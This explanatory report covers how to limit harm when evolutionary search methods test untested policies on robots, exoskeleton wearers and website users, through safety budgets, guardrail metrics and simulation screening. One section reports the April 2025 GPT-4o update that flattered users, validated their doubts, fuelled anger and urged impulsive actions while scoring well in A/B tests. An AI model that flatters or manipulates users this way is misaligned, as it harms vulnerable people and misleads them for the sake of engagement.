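# Limiting harm while a learning method tries many untested policies in the real world

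## How these searches work and where the danger comes from

An evolutionary search improves a policy by trying many random variations of it and keeping those that score best. A policy here means a rule or program that decides what a system does in each situation, such as how a robot moves its legs, how hard a motorized brace pushes on a walker's ankle, or which version of a web page a visitor gets. Engineers use these searches when they can measure how well a policy works but have no equations for calculating a better one.

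Most of these searches run in computer simulation, where a bad variation wastes only computing time. Some run on real machines or with real people, usually because nobody has a good enough simulator or because the final tuning has to happen on the actual hardware. A bad variation can then break a machine or injure someone, and often nobody knows it is bad until it has run.

In this report, a candidate is one policy that the search proposes to try, and a run is one real-world execution of a candidate. An evaluation is the run or runs used to score a candidate. The population is the set of candidates held at one time, and a generation is one round of creating, evaluating and selecting them. A harm event is one occurrence of the damage or injury that the operator wants to avoid. A candidate is unsafe if its safety score falls on the wrong side of a set threshold, or if its rate of harm events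 is above the rate the operator accepts. Exposure is the number of runs, people or hours for which unsafe candidates are in control, whether or not a harm event follows.

### One generation

In June 1964 Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, students at the Technical University of Berlin, used the first evolution strategy to try to reduce the drag on a jointed plate in a wind tunnel. According to *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002), the method had two rules. The first was to change all the variables at once, at random and mostly by small amounts. The second was to keep the new settings if they were at least as good as the old ones, and otherwise to go back.

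The plate had six planks and five adjustable hinges, which allowed about 345 million shapes. According to *Evolutionary Computation Classics* (2006), a blog history of the field, the students made the random changes by hand, throwing gaming chips that had a plus on one side and a minus on the other. Two pluses moved a hinge one way, two minuses moved it the other way, and a mixed throw left it alone. Then they measured the drag, kept the new shape or restored the old one, and threw again. The ideal shape was a flat plate, but they never quite reached it because their drag measurements could not distinguish flat from nearly flat. Every search of this kind can select only on differences that its measurements detect, including differences in safety.

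Random changes can make more progress per measurement than the standard alternative, which estimates which direction is uphill by nudging each variable separately. With n variables, that takes n + 1 measurements for every step. Schwefel compared the two in his 1965 diploma thesis, which *A Time Travel to the Early Theory of Evolution Strategies* summarizes. On a straight slope with two variables, the random strategy gains on average 0.342 of a step length per measurement, compared with 0.333 for the direction-finding one. The difference is trivial with two variables but grows as the number of variables increases. The random strategy also works better with noisy instruments, since it requires only knowing which of two settings is better, not by how much.

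Later versions hold a whole population. With μ parents and λ offspring, one generation goes like this:

1. Copy a parent, or mix the settings of several parents.
2. Add a random change to the result. Repeat until there are λ new candidates.
3. Run each new candidate and record its score.
4. Rank the candidates and keep the best μ as the next parents.
5. Start again, unless the time has run out or the scores have stopped improving.

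Step 4 has two versions. In "plus" selection the parents compete with their offspring, while in "comma" selection only the offspring compete. If an operator starts with a policy that has years of safe service, plus selection keeps it until enough others outscore it, but comma selection discards it after one generation, even if all its offspring are worse. Beyer and Schwefel warn that a comma strategy can diverge when the random changes are too large, though they also explain that people use it because it helps the search tune the size of its own changes. Neither version prevents a more dangerous policy from replacing a safe parent if it scores higher.

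Selection also comes too late to prevent harm, because it removes a bad candidate from the population only after the candidate has run. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, observe that plain evolutionary algorithms don't estimate a candidate's quality, or how uncertain that quality is, before evaluating it. They suggest that this, together with random variation's tendency to produce unexpected candidates, may explain why people have seldom applied such algorithms to problems with safety constraints.

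These searches spend most of their runs on inferior candidates, by design. In his 1971 dissertation, Rechenberg analysed two idealized problems and found that progress is fastest when roughly one change in five is an improvement. This led to the one-fifth rule, which makes changes smaller if fewer than 20 per cent of offspring beat their parents and larger if more do. A search that follows the rule spends about four runs in five on candidates that are no better than what the operator already had. Those candidates are not necessarily unsafe, but the rule also enlarges the changes after a streak of successes, so the next candidates land further from anything already tried just when the record looks most reassuring.

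Schwefel's next well-known experiment shows about that proportion. He and a colleague at the German electrical company AEG evolved the inner shape of a nozzle through which hot water flashes into steam, and about 200 generations brought 45 improvements. They had to build and test real nozzles because, as TU Dortmund's *Optimization of a Two-Phase Nozzle with an ES* explains, no simulation model existed. The set-up restricted the shapes that chance could produce. The nozzles consisted of conical segments that could not leave a break in the inner wall, the inlet was always 32 millimetres wide, and the narrowest point was always 6. The engineers fixed those dimensions for technical reasons, but the same kind of restriction works for safety, since nobody has to test a candidate that the equipment cannot form. The winning shape was so odd that the engineers took a while to understand why it worked.

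### CMA-ES

The searches that tune devices on people mostly use a more refined algorithm called CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. In place of a few separate parents it keeps a cloud. Imagine every possible combination of settings as a point in space, and a cloud that is dense in the middle and thins outward. Each new candidate is a random draw from the cloud. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, writes the draw like this:

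x = m + σ · N(0, C)

Here x is the candidate, m is the centre of the cloud and σ is its overall size. N(0, C) is a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution whose shape and tilt come from the covariance matrix C. After each generation the algorithm updates m, σ and C. The new centre is a weighted average of the best candidates, often the better half, with the most weight on the top scorer. The cloud stretches along the directions where earlier candidates succeeded. It grows when successive moves of the centre point the same way and shrinks when they cancel out.

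CMA-ES draws its candidates from a cloud with no edge, so some can land far from the centre. For any one setting, about one draw in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the centre, so a search of 400 candidates will produce about one such draw per setting on average. The number of settings matters even more. In a round cloud, a candidate's typical distance from the centre is about σ times the square root of the number of settings, which is 2σ for a device with four settings and 10σ for a controller with a hundred. A candidate can therefore be far from the policy that somebody checked even when the random change to each setting is small.

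The algorithm also uses only the order of the scores, not the gaps between them, so a candidate that threw its user to the floor and one that was slightly tiring can both come last in their generations and have the same effect on the next cloud. The shape of the cloud adapts to the objective alone. Hansen describes the aim as matching the contour lines of the function being optimized, so the cloud will stretch towards a hazard if the scores along the way are good. In the standard algorithm, safety affects the search only as far as the operator has included it in the score, though researchers have built versions that try to keep the samples among safe candidates.

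### Population-based training

In an evolution strategy, a candidate normally stays fixed while it runs, but in population-based training each member of the population learns as it runs. In the original method, from *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), every member trains by ordinary gradient methods, which adjust a neural network in small steps, using recent data to choose the direction. From time to time, a weak member copies the weights of a stronger one ("exploit"), then randomly changes its own hyperparameters ("explore"), the settings that control learning, such as the size of each adjustment.

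*Scaling Population-Based Reinforcement Learning with GPU Accelerated Simulation* (Shahid, Narang and colleagues, 2024) applied a typical method to simulated robots, with populations of 4 to 16 members. At fixed intervals, the program ranks the members by average reward. Each member of the bottom quarter gets a copy of a policy from the top quarter, with altered hyperparameters (in one variant, multiplied by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2). The other members continue training. With one common learning algorithm, the populations beat a single learner on three of four tasks and roughly matched it on the fourth.

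On real machines, the recipe would bring difficulties that a plain evolution strategy does not have. Each policy keeps changing between rankings, so a safety check on one version is weak evidence about later versions. If a top member has a dangerous behavior that its reward does not reveal, up to a quarter of the population may copy it at the next ranking. The original method also needs no central process to coordinate the members, which is convenient for computing but means that an operator who wants a single switch to stop them all will have to build it.

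### Changing the whole policy

Much of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, explores in another way. It keeps one policy and adds noise to the separate actions. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out both approaches, which in simplified notation look like this:

- Noise on actions: a = π(s; θ) + ε, with a fresh ε at every time step.
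- Noise on parameters: a = π(s; θ + ε), with one ε for the whole run.

In both lines, a is the action, s the current situation, π the policy, θ its parameters, and ε the random change. Evolutionary methods are among those that add noise to the parameters.

The difference matters when a random change makes a robot step too close to the edge of a stair. With noise on actions, the next action comes from the original policy plus new noise, so the robot may recover. With changed parameters, the policy gives the same action whenever the same situation recurs. *Switching Isotropic and Directional Exploration with Parameter Space Noise* (2018) counts this as an advantage because it makes exploration consistent, but it also means that the robot misjudges every stair until the run ends or somebody stops it.

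A changed policy, however, stays fixed once it is chosen, so an operator can simulate it, inspect its settings, and try it at low power before running exactly the same policy at full power. Nobody can check a stream of random actions in advance, because they are generated during the run. Noise at every step also makes delicate positioning harder. Whole-policy changes are therefore not obviously less safe, provided that someone checks them first.

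The number of runs is harder to justify. *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues, 2017) found that adding noise to parameters helped several standard reinforcement learning algorithms, but it notes that evolution strategies need significantly more samples because they ignore the order of events within a run. They reduce each run to one number, whether a fall happens in the third second or the thirtieth. More samples mean more runs, and each extra run on real equipment is another chance for harm.

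A small change to a safe policy's settings can be dangerous because it can produce a large change in what happens. Suppose a delivery robot travels at 1.9 metres per second, brakes when a person is 1 metre ahead and slows down at 2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 0.90 metres, so it stops 10 centimetres short. If its speed is raised by 8 per cent, the stopping distance becomes 1.05 metres and the robot hits the person. The faster policy also finishes the rounds sooner, so the search would rank it above its parent if nobody happened to step out during its evaluation.

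Machines that balance are even more sensitive, because each step of a walking robot starts from wherever the last one ended, and a slight error can grow until the robot falls. In a neural network, a single weight affects behaviour in many situations, so a change that helps on a dry floor may also alter what the robot does on a wet floor, which the evaluation never included. Lehman (2019) points out in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* that in some areas of robotics, most random changes to a working controller produce degenerate and possibly damaging behaviour.

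### Harm with the right objective

Some of these accidents happen because the objective was badly chosen. If a cleaning robot earns points for each mess it cleans up, it may learn to make messes. Lehman separates this kind of failure from the problem of safe exploration, which remains even when the objective is exactly right. His example is a cleaning robot that loses points for breaking a vase. The penalty is correct, and a fully trained robot would leave the vase alone. But the penalty comes only after a vase breaks, so the robot has to break one during training to receive it.

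Knowledge of what is unsafe therefore has to come from something other than the search's own accidents. Lehman can think of three sources: an accurate model of the world that reliably identifies catastrophes, data in which people have labelled all the possible causes of danger in the domain, and experience under an overseer who intervenes before an unsafe action takes effect. The first two require extensive knowledge of the domain and the third requires direct human intervention, so Lehman suspects that nobody can solve safe exploration without some form of human oversight.

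This argument seems right about guarantees, but it is stricter than practice requires. No real project has a list of *all* the dangers, and an operator who can accept a small safety budget (a fixed allowance of unsafe evaluations or harm events) can work with an imperfect model and a partial list. Overseers also have limits. A supervisor watching the faster delivery robot would have about 0.8 seconds between the start of braking and the collision.

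Lehman also mentions a less demanding tactic: keeping the changes small and favouring parents whose offspring tend to survive mutation. This assumes that larger changes are more likely to go wrong, which is often true. But someone still needs domain knowledge to decide how small the changes must be. For the delivery robot, a change of 8 per cent was too large, though 5 per cent would have been fine.

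### On real machines and real people

Evolution strategies were already moving away from wind-tunnel experiments by the time computers had become common on campuses. *Contemporary Evolution Strategies* describes a shift from expensive real experiments to simulation, which came with larger populations. Physical searches continued, though. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that a search over policy parameters gave four-legged robots better walking gaits than earlier hand-tuned or learned ones. Another group evolved the flapping rate and tail position of a mechanical bird while it flew on the end of a rotating arm. The arm allowed long flights and prevented crashes, so the search could try very bad ways of flying with little risk of damage.

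An exoskeleton is a motorized frame that assists the legs of the person inside it. The search looks for the pattern of assistance, or control law, with which the wearer burns the least energy. The method became widely known in 2017, when Zhang and colleagues reported that optimized assistance at one ankle reduced the energy used in walking by about 24 per cent on average, compared with wearing the same device while it gave no torque.

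*Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world* describes the procedure used in a later study. The participant walks on a treadmill for two minutes with each control law while the researchers estimate energy use from measurements of the participant's breathing. Eight control laws make a generation, so each generation takes 16 minutes of walking. CMA-ES then ranks the eight by energy use and updates its cloud over the four settings that define a control law. In the terms used above, each control law is a candidate, and each two-minute walk is both a run and a full evaluation.

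Two minutes is short, and four settings can produce far fewer surprises than a neural network could. The choice of starting point limits surprises further. In *Optimized hip–knee–ankle exoskeleton assistance at a range of walking speeds*, the first participant's search began from settings that had worked in earlier studies of single joints, the second participant's from the first's results, and the third's from the average of the first two. The researchers set the initial torques at 75 per cent of the optimized values and kept the timing the same. Whatever their reasons, it is sensible to start with gentle assistance, close to settings that people have already used.

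The early generations still deserve the most attention. *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Knee Exoskeleton Assistance* describes a search over two settings, the peak torques for bending and straightening the knee. It took 20 minutes, or 10 minutes per setting, compared with 12 to 36 minutes per setting in other CMA-ES studies. The torques fluctuated significantly at first and settled later, so the wearer feels the largest changes when the search has the least evidence.

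A commercial system that Miikkulainen and colleagues described in 2017 also ran evolution on live websites. Each candidate was a combination of page elements such as headlines, images and buttons, and its score was the share of visitors who did what the site's owner wanted. The risks are quite different from those of a treadmill because a poor page does each visitor very little harm but can reach thousands of them, and they have no reason to suspect that they are part of a search. The score also measures the owner's interest, so a page that misleads people into signing up would score well.

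Still, these are exceptions. Lehman notes that in robotics, evolution mostly happens in simulation first, and the policy then crosses what researchers call the reality gap, the mismatch between the simulator and the world. Shahid and colleagues trained their populations to pick up a nut with a simulated arm, so all the failures of training happened in simulation. The trained policies then ran on a real arm without further adaptation.

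Searching in simulation avoids most of the danger, but a policy can still fail in edge cases that the simulator leaves out. Simulation also offers no protection once the operator resumes evolution on the real machine to recover performance lost in the transfer, because each new variation then runs there untested. It is hard to say how often this has caused harm. Lehman observes that experimenters tend to build safeguards separately for each robot and are unlikely to consider a broken robot worth publishing, so a lack of reported accidents is weak evidence that a method is safe.

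## Defining harm and setting a limit before the search starts

Before the first generation runs, the operator has to decide what counts as harm, how to measure it and how much to accept. Once the scores are in, people will be tempted to excuse harm caused by a candidate they favour.

### The formal problem

Researchers call this kind of task a safe optimization problem. Kim and colleagues give a general version in their 2021 survey:

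- maximize f(x)
- subject to g(x) ≤ 0 for every feasibility constraint
- and s(x) ≥ h for every safety constraint

Here x is a candidate and f is the objective, the score that the search is meant to raise. Each safety function s gives the candidate a safety score, and h is the safety threshold for that score. A problem can have several safety functions, and a candidate is unsafe if any of its safety scores falls below its threshold. For a motorized brace, one safety function might measure the smallest gap between the wearer's toe and the floor during a two-minute walk, with a threshold of 10 millimetres, while another might depend on the pressure on the skin.

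The operator also supplies safe seeds, which are candidates known to be safe before the search begins, and sets the safety budget, which here is the number of unsafe evaluations allowed over the whole search. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022) write in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* that the budget usually ranges from zero to a small whole number. They cite a zero-budget search for patterns of electrical stimulation that would improve movement in rats with spinal cord injuries. A bad pattern could set back an animal's recovery. If a failure only crashes an expensive simulation, the budget can be much larger.

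Ordinary constrained optimization has feasibility constraints but no safety constraints. A feasibility constraint describes what is practical, such as the range of a motor. Breaking it does no serious damage, so an algorithm can do so any number of times and take a penalty each time. Breaking a safety constraint destroys something that the operator cannot get back, and too many violations end the search. The operator also usually has no formula for the safety function and learns its value only by running the candidate. A candidate can be feasible and still unsafe. For example, the brace's motor may be able to deliver a torque that the knee cannot take. An algorithm that finds a slightly worse policy may therefore be preferable if it tries fewer unsafe candidates during the search.

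A robot that wrecks itself may destroy the sensor recording the force, so the operator learns that the candidate was unsafe but not by how much. Measurement noise can also let a candidate slightly below the threshold pass. The threshold should therefore be set some distance from the point at which people get hurt.

The share of unsafe candidates depends heavily on which part of the space is searched. Kim and colleagues set the thresholds in their 2022 test problems so that between 65 and 95 per cent of the whole space was unsafe. Random sampling of that space would exceed a limit of three unsafe trials within about six draws. A search that starts from a good, safe candidate and makes small changes should do far better, but someone has to estimate how much better.

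### Four things to limit

The formal problem measures harm by the number of unsafe candidates. An operator could instead limit exposure, harmful events, or harm weighted by severity, and the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two plans.

Suppose a company has three plans for tuning its delivery robots. Plan A runs slow robots in a closed yard. Plan B screens the candidate policies carefully and then gives each one 100 runs in a warehouse. Plan C gives each candidate a single run at full speed on a busy pavement. The figures below are invented and count only the harm done by unsafe candidates.

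| Plan | Unsafe candidates | Exposure (runs) | Expected harm events | Severity of each event | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: closed yard | 4 | 20 | 10 | 1 (scuffed panel) | 10 |
| B: warehouse | 2 | 200 | 4 | 5 (bruise) | 20 |
| C: busy pavement | 8 | 8 | 1 | 100 (broken leg) | 100 |

Plan B is best if the company counts unsafe candidates, Plan C if it measures exposure or counts harm events, and Plan A if it weights harm events by severity. The last column depends on someone's judgement that a broken leg is a hundred times as bad as a scuffed panel. If a broken leg were only ten times as bad, Plans A and C would tie.

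People care most about harm events, but counting them gives poor early warning. A candidate that injures someone in 2 per cent of its runs has about a 90 per cent chance of completing five runs without incident. Counting the candidates that a safety function rates as unsafe gives earlier warning, provided that the function tracks the real danger. Most research uses measures of this kind. Kim and colleagues list measures that include the number of unsafe evaluations, the proportion of candidates that survive and the size of the region judged safe, but none of the measures they list accounts for severity. That is fine when every failure does about the same damage, such as breaking one test kit. When injuries could vary widely in severity, it is safer to set a separate limit for each level of injury, because in a single weighted total, avoiding enough bruises can offset a death.

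### Expected harm

The weighted total is still useful for planning. For each candidate, multiply the number of runs by the chance of a harm event per run and by the severity of the event, then add up the results:

expected harm = Σ nᵢ · rᵢ · cᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of runs for candidate i, rᵢ is its harm rate per run and cᵢ is the severity of its harm events. In Plan B, two unsafe candidates with 100 runs each, a harm rate of 2 per cent and a severity of 5 give 2 × 100 × 0.02 × 5 = 20. The sum should also include the candidates that count as safe, since few are completely harmless. If Plan B has 200 candidates and each of the other 198 bruises somebody once in 10,000 runs, together they add almost 10 to the total.

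An operator can reduce the total harm from unsafe candidates by letting fewer of them through, giving each candidate fewer runs, or making the consequences milder with lower speeds, padding or a harness. These factors multiply, so halving all three cuts the harm to an eighth. Changing one can also affect the others. Fewer runs make the scores noisier, so the search is more likely to choose the wrong parents, and a slow robot will not show faults that appear only at full speed.

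An expected value is also a poor guide to how the search will look to the people running it. Plan C has about a one in three chance of hurting nobody, and if that happens, it will seem to have been the most careful of the three plans.

### A budget for 200 candidates

If a search tries 200 candidates, in ten generations of 20, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of being unsafe, the search has about a 98 per cent chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of trying at least one unsafe candidate. On average, it will try four. A budget of three unsafe candidates doesn't help much, because the search has a 57 per cent chance of exceeding it.

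It is more useful to start with the budget and work out how rare unsafe candidates must be. The table shows the largest share of unsafe candidates that gives 95 per cent confidence of staying within the budget. It also shows how many candidates someone would have to test, finding none unsafe, to show that the share is that low.

| Safety budget | Largest unsafe share | Clean candidates needed to show it |
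|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.026% (about 1 in 3,900) | about 11,700 |
| 3 | 0.68% (about 1 in 150) | about 440 |

The last column comes from the statistical rule of three. If n candidates are all clean, the true unsafe share is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. This is because, if the share is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n.

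Even with a budget of three, the operator would need more than twice as many test candidates as the search contains. Testing them on the real equipment would also expose people to the risk that the budget was supposed to limit. Finishing the whole search without a single unsafe candidate would show only that the unsafe share was below about 1.5 per cent. Most of the confidence has to come from other sources, such as a good simulator, physical limits on what the equipment can do, or knowledge of how quickly safety changes between neighbouring candidates.

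All these figures hold only if candidates fail independently, which is doubtful in an evolutionary search because siblings share most of their settings. Suppose the 200 candidates come in 40 families of five, and each family is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe. With the same unsafe share of 0.68 per cent, the chance of exceeding a budget of three rises from 5 per cent to 24 per cent, because one unsafe family is enough to exceed it. With a budget of zero and an unsafe share of 0.026 per cent, however, the same grouping lowers the chance of trying any unsafe candidate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, because the unsafe candidates are concentrated in fewer families.

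Shared faults weaken the evidence from testing. If 440 candidates pass but come from 88 families with shared faults, they count as only 88 independent observations. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the unsafe share is then about 3.4 per cent, five times the figure the operator wanted.

The share of unsafe policies will also change as selection changes the population, so a lack of harm in the first generation is weak evidence about the tenth. For the same reason, a budget of three for the whole search doesn't determine how many each generation may use.

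### Average harm and harm to one person

So far a harm rate has meant an average over everybody, which can hide harm to individuals. Suppose that 10 per cent of wearers stumble with the old control law and 10 per cent stumble with a new one. If the same people stumble both times, the change has hurt nobody, but if they are entirely different people, it has hurt 10 per cent of wearers and helped another 10 per cent. The stumbles alone can't show which is true if each person used only one of the two control laws. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the tightest limits that such data can place on the share of people who are worse off, and argues that an average effect of zero isn't enough to call a change harmless.

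*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) applies this idea to policy learning. It defines an action as harmful if the person's outcome is worse than it would have been under a reference action. In an invented example, four patients can each have surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times produces the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient would have done better on medication. Surgery followed by medication lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

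Their method subtracts a penalty from each outcome in proportion to the estimated harm rate and then learns a policy in the usual way. If the outcomes follow bell curves, the harm rate is

Φ((r₀ − r₁) / σ), where σ² = σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

In this formula, r₁ and r₀ are the average outcomes under the new action and the reference action, σ₁ and σ₀ are their standard deviations, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes the same person would have under each action. Nobody can measure ρ if each person gets only one of the actions, but it strongly affects the result. Suppose the new action is better by 1 point on average and both standard deviations are 2. The new action harms 36 per cent of people if ρ is 0, 13 per cent if ρ is 0.9, and nobody if ρ is 1. Li and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis over a range of plausible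 values of ρ.

They also applied the method to the records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. A policy that ignored harm had an estimated harm rate of 27 per cent. The penalty lowered the rate to between 6.5 and 13 per cent, depending on its size and on ρ, and reduced the average outcome by 6 to 19 per cent. The exact reduction in harm is hard to interpret because the reported harm rate of the first policy is the same for every value of ρ, but according to the formula it should depend on ρ. It is still plausible that accepting a modestly lower average outcome can greatly reduce the number of people who end up worse off.

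The method learns from existing records and tries nothing new on patients, so it does not replace a safety budget in a live search. But its definition of harm also suits exoskeleton trials, with the safe seed as the reference. Exoskeleton researchers have an advantage over surgeons because the same wearer can walk several times with both the safe seed and the new control law. The researchers can then estimate the difference for that person, as long as fatigue and practice don't distort the comparison. They can also set the limit for each person, for example that no wearer may stumble noticeably more often than with the safe seed.

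### Guardrail metrics

Companies also set safety thresholds when they experiment on their users. In an A/B test, a company shows a change to a random group of users and compares them with a group that did not get it. The threshold applies to a guardrail metric, a measurement that the company is not trying to improve but will not let fall by more than a set amount.

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how Spotify does this. An experiment might aim to increase the minutes of music people play, with podcast minutes as a guardrail in case the extra music replaces podcasts. Spotify also checks all these metrics for deterioration, and others, such as the share of users whose app crashes.

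The guardrail test assumes that a change causes a loss at least as large as the limit, and passes the change only if the data rule this out. An ordinary test for harm assumes there is none. Suppose the limit is a loss of 1 per cent, and the data show a loss of 0.2 per cent, give or take 1.5 percentage points. The ordinary test finds no significant harm, but the guardrail test fails the change because the true loss could be as high as 1.7 per cent. Clinical trials make a similar distinction between measures of a drug's effectiveness and measures of its safety, and any search that can hurt people should use the stricter guardrail test.

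Airbnb requires experiments to collect enough data that the uncertainty in a metric is smaller than a set fraction of the limit (InfoQ, *Airbnb*, 2021). For especially sensitive metrics, such as revenue, any statistically significant fall leads to a review, however small. The system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and Airbnb stopped about five of them.

These rules suit a company judging one change at a time. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that when a change must pass every guardrail, each guardrail doesn't need a stricter significance level. But that result does not cover picking a winner from many candidates. If four of the 200 candidates are just past the limit, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 19 per cent. Choosing the candidate with the best estimates makes this worse, because chance errors have often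 made that candidate look better than it is.

Kim, Byun and Jang (2026), in *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, used a simulator built from 3.1 million ride-hailing trips in New York to compare rules for choosing driver payment plans. A company can pay drivers to work in certain zones, but this may draw them away from neighbouring zones where passengers already wait longest. The guardrail limited how many trips those zones could lose. When the rule relied on the best estimates alone, 16 per cent of its selections broke the guardrail. When it used cautious lower limits that held for all candidate plans at once and allowed for bias in the estimates, 2 of 3,571 selections (0.06 per cent) did. However, in about a quarter of the simulations no new plan qualified under the cautious limits, and the company kept its existing arrangement. The protection can fail if the payments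 affect other zones in ways that the model leaves out.

Automated searches on real users already face this problem. *AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that propose, program and test changes to recommendations on the Chinese video app Kuaishou. In three weeks they produced 374 ideas and launched 100 of them on live users, and 10 were good enough to keep. Guardrails block severe damage, but a change that does moderate damage can still go ahead after a review if its benefit is large enough. The system also combines several business measures into one score, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. This is a reasonable way to trade watch time against advertising revenue, but if injuries were treated the same way, a large enough benefit could justify exceeding the limit on them.

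People are also tempted to make exceptions of this kind after they see the results. Spotify advises users of its experimentation software to define guardrails before an experiment, because people who wait for the results will find a way to explain away every regression.

### The GPT-4o update

Guardrails also cover only the harms that somebody thought to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

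OpenAI chose the update through a process much like one generation of an evolutionary search. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that engineers made many versions of the model with slightly different recipes. They kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety evaluations and A/B tested those on some users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back every day when they used it.

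The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off, but they had no measurement to weigh against the good results. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet its release process included no test for it, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI relied on the metrics, began the release on 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the 27th the problem was clear, and on Monday the company started to restore the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a short release exposed many people to the flawed model.

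A larger A/B test with the same metrics would probably have made HH look even better. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more balanced one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right and 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The study measured intentions straight after the conversation, not what people later did, but the more harmful chatbot also received the higher ratings.

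The worst harm may also have fallen on too few people to change an average. When OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users, which would be about seven people in a test group of 10,000. The chatbot didn't necessarily cause these signs. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Those cases can't all be blamed on HH, because it was in general use for only a few days.

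The version that OpenAI restored was not a proper safe seed either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the last couple of updates, including the restored one, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. That version had been in service for about a month, but nobody had shown that it was safe in this respect. Likewise, when the rule of three is applied to 440 clean candidates, the result covers only the harms that the tests could have detected.

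OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It has also committed to blocking a release when expert judgement or rough proxy measurements indicate a problem, even if the A/B tests look good. Anyone planning a search can similarly list the possible harms and identify which measurement would change if each one occurred. For any harm without such a measurement, the plan should name a person who can veto a candidate without quantitative evidence.

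## Screening candidates before they run in the real world

The easiest way to stay within a safety budget is to reject unsafe candidates before they run. An operator can test each candidate in simulation, estimate its results from records of earlier policies, or have a trained classifier or human reviewer check it. All of these screens let some unsafe candidates through. Simulation results are unreliable where the simulator differs from the real machine, records contain little evidence about candidates that act unlike earlier policies, and classifiers and reviewers miss dangers they have not seen before.

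### The gap between simulation and reality

Searches for robot policies almost have to use simulation, because real-world trials can't be sped up. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues, 2018) describes a project that needed about 800,000 grasps, which took 6 to 14 robot arms two months.

The delivery robot shows how a small simulator error can cause a collision. Suppose the simulated robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and the search looks for the highest speed at which it stops within 1 metre. The limit is 2 metres per second, so the search might settle on 1.99, which gives a simulated stopping distance of 0.99 metres. If the real floor is a little smoother and the robot brakes at only 1.8 metres per second squared, it needs 1.10 metres and hits the person. At 1.7 metres per second it would still have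 stopped in time, but searching for the highest speed left almost no margin for error.

An operator who is unsure about the floor can simulate a range of braking rates, say from 1.6 to 2.4, and require the robot to stop in time at all of them. This limits the top speed to 1.79 metres per second. The robot loses about a tenth of its speed and is safe on the real floor, but not on wet leaves, where it brakes at 1.2.

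### Choosing from an archive

*SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) combines this kind of worst-case simulation with feedback from the real robot. In its main experiment, a robot arm hits an ice hockey puck towards a target, and the puck must stay at least 10 centimetres from the edge of the table.

The work in simulation uses MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that collects many different good policies instead of a single best one. It divides the table into a grid and keeps an archive of the safest policy it has found for sending the puck to each cell. It makes a new candidate by copying a policy from the archive and changing it slightly at random, then simulates the candidate under several values of friction. The worst result becomes the candidate's safety score. The candidate enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it is safer than the policy already there.

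The real arm then tries policies from the archive one at a time. A statistical model called a Gaussian process, which the next section explains, predicts each policy's safety score and how uncertain the prediction is. The predictions start from the simulated scores and change after each real shot. SafeAPT chooses the next policy with this rule:

LCB(x) = μ(x) − κσ(x)

ESI(x) = EI(x) if LCB(x) ≥ h, and 0 otherwise

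Here μ is the predicted safety score, σ is the standard deviation of the prediction, and h is the safety threshold. The operator sets κ, and a larger value means more caution. LCB is the lower confidence bound on safety. EI, the expected improvement, is the average gain over the best reward so far, counting a worse result as zero. The arm runs the policy with the highest expected safe improvement (ESI).

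In the invented example below, the threshold is 10 centimetres and κ is 2.

| Policy | EI | Predicted distance from edge | Lower limit | ESI | Chance of being safe | EI × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 30 ± 12 cm | 6 cm | 0 | 95% | 0.19 |
| B | 0.12 | 22 ± 4 cm | 14 cm | 0.12 | 99.9% | 0.12 |
| C | 0.05 | 35 ± 5 cm | 25 cm | 0.05 | over 99.9% | 0.05 |

SafeAPT would run B. An older rule, which multiplies the expected improvement by the chance of being safe (last column), would run A. Under that rule, a large enough expected improvement can outweigh almost any danger.

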